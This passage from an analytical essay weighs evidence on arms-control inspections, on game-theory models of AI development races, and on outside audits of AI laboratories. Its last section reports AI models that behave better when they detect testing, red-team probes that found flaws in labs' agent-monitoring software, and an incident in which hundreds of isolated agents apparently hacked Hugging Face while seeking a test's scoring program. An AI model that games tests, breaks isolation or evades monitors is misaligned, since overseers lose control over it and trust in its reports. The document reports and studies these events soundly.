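Governments have still allowed inspections before a treaty required them. The Soviet Union let American scientists put seismometers near its main test site in 1986, and many countries opened chemical plants before there was a chemical treaty. The model may fail to account for this partly because it assumes that both states already know how well any inspection would work. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments did not know this, and the Joint Verification Experiment helped them find out. The model offers a reasonable argument against a one-sided invitation to a hostile neighbour. It is much less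 relevant to a trial of how accurate inspections are, because it leaves out the uncertainty that makes such a trial useful.

### Saddam's palaces

Iraq fits the model's assumptions well. It had possessed chemical and biological weapons, had come close to building a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War of 1991, and still had the scientists to start again. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war. For years afterwards Iraq hid most of its biological programme, which came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. The United States could not rely on satellites and spies, so it needed inspectors with very wide access.

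But the United States was also trying to bring down Saddam's government. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and a search would show how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so investigating the concealment could also expose his security arrangements.

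Coe and Vaynman take much of this evidence from a 2018 study by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. In recordings American forces captured after the invasion, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the Security Office.

The recordings are the better evidence, because the speakers had no foreign audience to persuade. The pattern of obstruction could fit either explanation, since a government with hidden weapons might well have kept them in the same places. The main reason to favour Saddam's fear for his safety as the explanation is that Iraq had no active programme to hide after 1996.

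A rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found no evidence for this and plenty against it. Other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have blanketed the country for far less than the cost of a war. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion and settled the question at modest cost despite an insurgency. But the Survey Group worked in a country whose government had fallen and whose officials were often in custody, so its success doesn't show that inspectors could have satisfied Washington while Saddam was in power.

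Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That assumes American leaders would have left Saddam alone once they were sure he had no weapons. They might have, but the US government had spent years trying to overthrow him and had other reasons to want him gone.

### Battleships, bare cupboards and the Cold War

After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. They discussed similar limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily a state could check on its rivals from outside. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British navy's leaders thought they would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another", and the naval treaties did not provide for inspections.

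Aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have coped with this. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors in its own depots. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as nobody knew. A British minister described the problem as the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn how weak the American defenses in the Philippines were.

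The British evidence comes from confidential government papers, so it is a good guide to what officials feared, but it doesn't match the model very closely. In the model, inspections are dangerous because the inspecting state may use the information to attack or outbuild its host. Britain mainly feared that France would see that Britain was too weak to keep its promise to help against a German attack. Inspections can therefore also hurt a host by alarming allies that depend on its strength.

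Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference records for the alternative explanation that the powers were trying to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. In those records, each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

During the Cold War, officials on both sides described the trade-off in almost the same terms as the model. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though it found no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

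The talks on intermediate-range missiles are the most useful case because the same two governments failed and then succeeded. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realized that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into factories that held stealth and radar secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for regular access to only one missile factory. They also designed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The two sides signed the treaty in December 1987.

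This is good evidence that better-designed inspections can make a deal possible. It is less clear whether Soviet leaders wanted a deal before or after they decided that the risks of inspection were small. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement, which gave him a reason to see those risks as small.

Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq, the interwar period and the Cold War because they involved different periods, weapons and kinds of government, and together covered every outcome the theory predicts. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off can block a deal, but they are not a representative sample of failed negotiations, so they can't show how often it does.

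Some arms-control failures had other causes. Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks have influence mainly because the trade-off makes convincing inspections too dangerous to accept. That is hard to square with the US Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban in 1999, since many opponents had doubts about America's own warheads.

### Technologies that make the trade-off worse

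Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for weapons that resemble civilian goods or are kept near other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe tested similar ideas on their 24 military technologies.

They judged how easily an observer could tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, based on what it looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. They measured how widespread it was by its range of uses and its cost. A technology could change category as it developed, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

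| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and combat aircraft. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

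The only agreement in the last group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as support for their argument because governments had no good way to verify it.

Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In the 1960s American analysts could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily. By the 1970s spacecraft could dock with one another, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. When the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. The talks were already stuck before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations in 1979, which weakens the alternative explanation that they failed because of worsening relations.

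The two studies disagree about why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could easily tell the two programmes apart, because space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. Satellites improved at about the same time, and both changes probably helped. The disagreement matters in practice because a government can build a better satellite without anyone's consent but can't make a rival's civilian technology look different from the rival's weapons.

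Vaynman and Volpe apply their findings to AI only briefly, at the end. They expect military AI systems to look much like civilian ones, with any differences hidden in the source code, so an inspector would need to examine a system's inner workings. Governments would resist, because even a limited look at an algorithm might reveal something about other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how they will use AI rather than on what they may build, since other states can observe the effects of an action. But a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

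Vaynman and Volpe's evidence for this forecast is weaker than their confident wording suggests. Their 24 technologies don't include AI. They left out technologies such as electricity that merely improve other weapons, because states often have little to gain from limiting such technologies, yet their conclusion describes AI as this kind of enabling technology. Their comparison of AI with cyber weapons and spacecraft is sensible, but it is an analogy rather than a finding from their data.

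### Political upheaval as an opening

The chances of an arms control agreement can change in a year, even though the nature of a technology changes slowly. Vaynman's central claim in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) is that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics become unstable, because other governments are then less sure how it will behave. Her data include about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

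Vaynman uses "instability" or "volatility" to mean political changes large enough to raise the possibility of a new foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or widespread protests. Other governments only have to doubt that the rival will go on as before, and the change need not be for the better.

She describes two ways this doubt leads to an agreement. In the first, which she calls hedging, countries that had trusted each other may write down an informal understanding and add some light reporting, in case the new government is less friendly. In the second, which she calls risking, countries that had expected each other to cheat may decide that an agreement is now worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections.

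A simple calculation shows how risking works. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 points to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 4 points when inspectors catch the cheating early and 30 when there are no inspectors. A government that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat expects to lose 2.6 points even with inspections, so it stays out. If a change of leader lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it expects to lose 14 points without inspections but to gain 1.6 with them, so it has a reason to sign even though it still thinks the rival will probably cheat.

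To test the idea, Vaynman compared pairs of states, including pairs that signed no agreement. She used records of leadership and cabinet changes, strikes, riots and demonstrations to test whether such volatility made an agreement more likely and whether it affected how much monitoring the agreement contained. On average, volatility made agreements more likely. She also checked other explanations, such as the balance of military power.

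Political upheavals rarely change only one thing, which weakens this kind of evidence. A new leader may create uncertainty but may also want a deal. Gorbachev did both in Vaynman's longest case study, the missile treaty of 1987. She argues that American officials could not be sure at the time that he wanted a deal. Three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers, meanwhile, were trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections meant for American policy.

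In her earlier work with Coe, Vaynman attributed the same treaty to safer inspections. The two explanations are compatible, since a new leadership was more likely to question the generals' claims about the dangers of inspection. But one treaty is not enough evidence to tell which mattered more.

If Vaynman is right, the best time for an early audit would be soon after the host's government changes, when the rival's officials are least sure of their opinions and most likely to revise them. From an audit, they could still learn only what the host was building, not what its new leaders intended to do with it.

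### Iran opens its doors twice

Iran has twice accepted wider inspections under an Additional Protocol that it had signed but not ratified. An Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about a country's nuclear work and access to more places than ordinary inspections do. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily. It stopped in February 2006, after the agency's governing board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

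Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016, as part of the nuclear deal it had made the year before with the United States and five other powers. Iran stopped in February 2021. By then the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions, and Iran's parliament had passed a law to end the extra access unless Iran got relief from them.

This access was fragile in both periods because Iran had not ratified the protocol and could withdraw the access when it wanted to pressure other governments. The record also gives little support to the idea that openness alone reassures a rival. Wider access did not prevent the board's vote in 2006. In 2018 the United States abandoned the deal while inspectors still had their extra access, because its objections went beyond what inspectors could check.

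Iran also limited what inspectors might learn under the 2015 deal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the deal provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, which held few other military secrets, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Easy access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack. They cite a 2015 newspaper article by the political scientist Austin Long titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal". Critics complained that leaving out the bases made cheating easier. Coe and Vaynman accept that the monitoring was imperfect but think Iran might have refused anything stricter.

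It is plausible that Iran kept inspectors away from its bases because it feared an air strike, but its behaviour alone can't confirm this, since a government hiding weapons work there would have done the same. In Iraq, it took an invasion and captured recordings to tell these two motives apart.

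## Whether knowing a rival's progress slows a race: cases and models

An invading army also established that Nazi Germany was not close to an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had driven the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, from the beginning. If learning that a rival is behind slows a race, the project should have slowed once the Americans found out.

### Two rivals that turned out to be behind

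In late 1943 the United States set up Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed Allied troops through Europe looking for German atomic research. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the team had found in the Strasbourg office of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The following April the team reached Germany's last reactor experiment, in a cave at Haigerloch in the south-west. The reactor had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

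Mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one did not stop it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project for that reason at the end of the year, but hardly any of his colleagues followed him. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was plainly coming. It also quotes Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to look into atomic weapons but told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

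The second case began in October 1957, when Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. American reconnaissance satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence analysts had cut their estimate to a few dozen launchers at most. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true figures for 1961 at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

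By their count the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built over nine tenths of that force after learning that it was ahead. They blame secrecy for the build-up and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly showing what it had. Secrecy is a fair explanation of the American rush before 1961, but a poor one of the next four years, when the United States knew it was ahead and built faster.

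In both cases the programme had other reasons to continue. The bomb could be used against Japan, and the missiles had factories, budgets and military backers, as well as a rival that might catch up. The cases can't show what the United States would have done if it hadn't learned that its rival was behind. It might have built even more missiles. Neither discovery was an audit, since Germany was being overrun and the Soviet Union had not agreed to the satellites. The United States was also ahead both times, so the cases don't show how a country reacts when it learns it is behind.

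### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to *µ* with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

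A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overturn any lead, but if *µ* is 10, it usually can't.

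The model's equilibrium is a set of choices in which none of the *n* teams could do better by changing only its own safety level. It depends on what the teams know.

If nobody knows any capabilities, including their own, every team chooses the same *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also costs *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at:

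*s* = *µ* / (*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the answer becomes:

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is smaller

Strong teams are more careful here because they expect to win.

If everyone's capability is public, the only thing that matters is the lead, *Δ*, of the best team over the second best:

*s* = *Δ* / *e* for the leader, or 1 if that is smaller

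The second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ* to overtake. Its payoff would then be about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to *Δ*/*e*.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, both for two particular pairs of capabilities and averaged over all possible pairs.

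| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.6 and 1.4 | Capabilities 1.6 and 0.4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

The leader has the same capability in both pairs. When it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 in each. When it also knows its rival's, it chooses 0.2 against the close rival and 1 against the distant one. On average, the harm from disclosure outweighs the benefit.

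The difference grows as skill becomes more important. When capabilities are private, only a weak team is careless, so a careless team can win only if both teams are weak. The chance of that falls as 1/*µ*². When capabilities are public, the winner can be careless if the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls as 1/*µ*. With *µ* = 10 and *e* still at 1, the average risk is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public.

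Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more the teams know, the greater the danger, but this does not always follow from their formulas. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the average risk is 50 per cent when teams know nothing, 78 per cent when they know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know both teams' capabilities. For two teams, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private whenever *µ* is no larger than *e* and *e* is below 1. A runner-up that could tolerate the leader's success gives up more readily once it sees that it is behind, so the leader can take more care.

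The first row of the table is of little use in judging how an audit would affect the race. It described AI research reasonably well in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work or who was good at it. A frontier developer now knows much more about its own models, so an audit that a rival can read would move the race from the second row to the third.

The model also leaves out the main reason for an audit before an agreement, because its teams choose once and can't make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

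### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the scoring and the payoffs but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, which has two states, a higher score only improves a state's odds:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

Here *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in *k* gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

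This change reverses the ranking over much of the range, so that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the ranking switches at about *m* = 6. Below that, two states that can see they are close gain little by cutting corners, because luck may decide the race anyway, and both quickly become more careful. With private information, a weak state keeps taking risks for longer because it assumes that its rival is probably stronger.

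Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, and greater decisiveness still generally brings greater risk, whatever the states know. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. This made the race more dangerous under all three information conditions, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI seems closer to this version, since the company in second place also trains and releases powerful models.

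They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and the project later went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a risk the team had calculated to be very small. The sequence fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised spending and tolerance of risk regardless of how certain the physics was.

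The space race is their example of public information in a close contest. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave a delayed American project new priority, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. This is better evidence than the atomic bomb case, because a visible event came just before a change of policy. But the Americans saw a rival succeed, and an audit might instead show that a rival is struggling.

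### Seeing a rival slow down

In both models, information about who is ahead arrives only once. In two newer papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study what happens when each side can watch the other over time and respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by that point. If a firm takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops alone loses ground for too long before its rival responds.

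Learning about a rival sooner doesn't always help, however. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is sensible, rather than reckless and never going to stop. When a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to detect on average, sensible firms can still stop together on a known date. When detection takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each would rather keep going for a while to check that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6 units, cooperation becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can count on a sensible rival to respond quickly. An audit that improved monitoring a little could therefore do harm, even where a larger improvement would help.

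Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to the debate about AI. In it, firms choose their speed instead of a stopping date, while safety research advances at a steady rate, *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms are "pacing" if their capabilities grow no faster than safety. Racing ahead of safety creates a risk of disaster. New models stay hidden inside a firm for a period *L* before release, so a firm that breaks away can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices.

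The longest hiding period that still allows pacing depends on how dangerous it is to race. To put numbers on this, suppose that a year at top speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.8 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.5, that firms discount the future at 0.4 a year, and that safety advances at half of top speed. These values are only illustrative. If the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the paper's formulas give:

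| Disaster rate per year | Longest hiding period that allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | None: the firms race even if nothing is hidden |
| 0.16 | About 2 months |
| 0.20 | About 10 months |
| 0.30 | About 3 years |
| 0.40 or more | Any |

Transparency matters most when firms think the danger is moderate. If they think it is small, seeing inside each other's laboratories won't make them slow down, and if they think it is very large, they will slow down either way. Real developers disagree about the danger, which the model doesn't allow for.

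The paper suggests that an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could shorten the hiding period by reporting on models before release. The result supports this idea, but joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the hiding period is, so an evaluator could make restraint possible without bringing it about. The model also assumes that the rival believes what it sees. The paper is about profit-seeking firms and says only that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

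### What would decide between them

The size of the lead matters in every model, but not always in the same direction. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team far behind gives up because winning wouldn't be worth the extra risk, though this depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wide gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A bitter enemy may not give up even when it has no hope of catching up, as North Korea showed by building nuclear weapons despite the United States' lead. An audit that revealed a large American lead in AI might therefore calm a Chinese government that expected to tolerate the lead,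 but alarm one that didn't.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, under all three information conditions, states tend to take fewer precautions when losing would be worse for them. They expect little corner-cutting in a race to build the next fighter jet, even between bitter rivals, because coming second would be only slightly worse than coming first. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard stays out of the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is within a middle range. A government would need to know the gap before offering such a pact, which is a better reason for an early audit than the hope that the findings alone will calm the rivals.

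*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. The remedies the paper examines include mergers and ways for firms to commit to restraint, but its model isn't about disclosure.

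The effect of an audit also depends heavily on what the rival already knows. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States probably couldn't hide from China that it was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. If so, an audit would reveal less than its supporters or critics suppose. But those signs indicate a project's size better than its success, since outsiders might see no sign of a better algorithm.

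Whether a small lead would be decisive is the hardest of these facts to establish, because AI has no agreed finishing line. The race is closer to the version where openness helps if a small lead brings only a few months of better sales, and closer to the version where openness between near-equals is dangerous if a developer could use that lead to automate its research and pull away for good. The two sides may also disagree about which race they are in. A government that thinks the next few months will be decisive will treat an audit showing a close rival as a reason to hurry, even if the rival reads the same findings calmly.

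Emery-Xu and colleagues also note as a limitation that the states in their model don't choose what to reveal. Real governments do, and one that followed these models would invite auditors when the gap is wide and keep them out when it is narrow. Its rival would soon learn to treat a refusal as a sign that the race is close, which is the belief the refusal was meant to prevent.

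## Outside audits of AI laboratories, 2023 to December 2026

AI developers already have to choose what to reveal. In early 2023, OpenAI let ARC Evals, a small nonprofit now called METR, test early versions of GPT-4. The testers warned that they could not reliably judge the model's dangers without working with the final version and training it further themselves. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but had no formal arrangement with it. By October 2026, six METR employees had desks and company computers at Anthropic.

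### From finished models to work in progress

At first, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint test of such a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90 per cent of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones. Once Anthropic had released the model, foreign governments could check such figures by running similar tests themselves.

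A company may use a model for months to write its own software before selling the model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, so testing them only at release is not enough. UK AISI suggested testing at intervals instead, for example when a model in training beats the previous best scores or when its developer connects it to new tools.

The tests were also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many early tests treated a model as a chatbot and only asked it questions. Newer models work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Some can also tell when they are being tested and behave better, so Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, wanted evaluators to have deeper access.

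Outside evaluators gained access gradually. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work (METR, 2025). METR read the unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence and concluded that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Readers couldn't see the missing passages, but they had an outside opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them.

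In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study that assessed four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of single models. It examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and found several weaknesses.

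### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

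Testing the finished model before release would have come too late, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing. Questioning one model at a time would also have revealed little about how hundreds of agents behave together.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six days. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

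The investigators therefore relied on AI to read the records of an AI attack. If OpenAI had given them more files, they couldn't have read those either, though more days and more people would have helped.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI computers that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

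OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### Two promises and an accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. The first step he proposed was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

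On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI later said its outside assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

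Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, found that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

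The companies feared that an evaluator might take their secrets to a competitor. The safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may also be relevant to judging a model's risks. That makes managed access, the chemical treaty's way of shielding unrelated secrets, harder to apply in an AI laboratory.

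METR published its own proposals in October. It wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It thought evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.

### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The table summarizes the seven arrangements.

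| Host and evaluator | People and time | Subject | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: METR | Six people, from October | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | No veto. Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Early stage | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
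| Anthropic: Accenture | Early stage, with investment planned over five years | Tests of models and their safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI: METR | A first phase covering one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
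| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Ongoing work alongside OpenAI's researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's own use |

METR has much broader access at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI. The METR team's access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share design details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR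 must also keep the team's work secret from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority over banks, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

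Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Evaluators on the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is on the third, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access once the review was finished.

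METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

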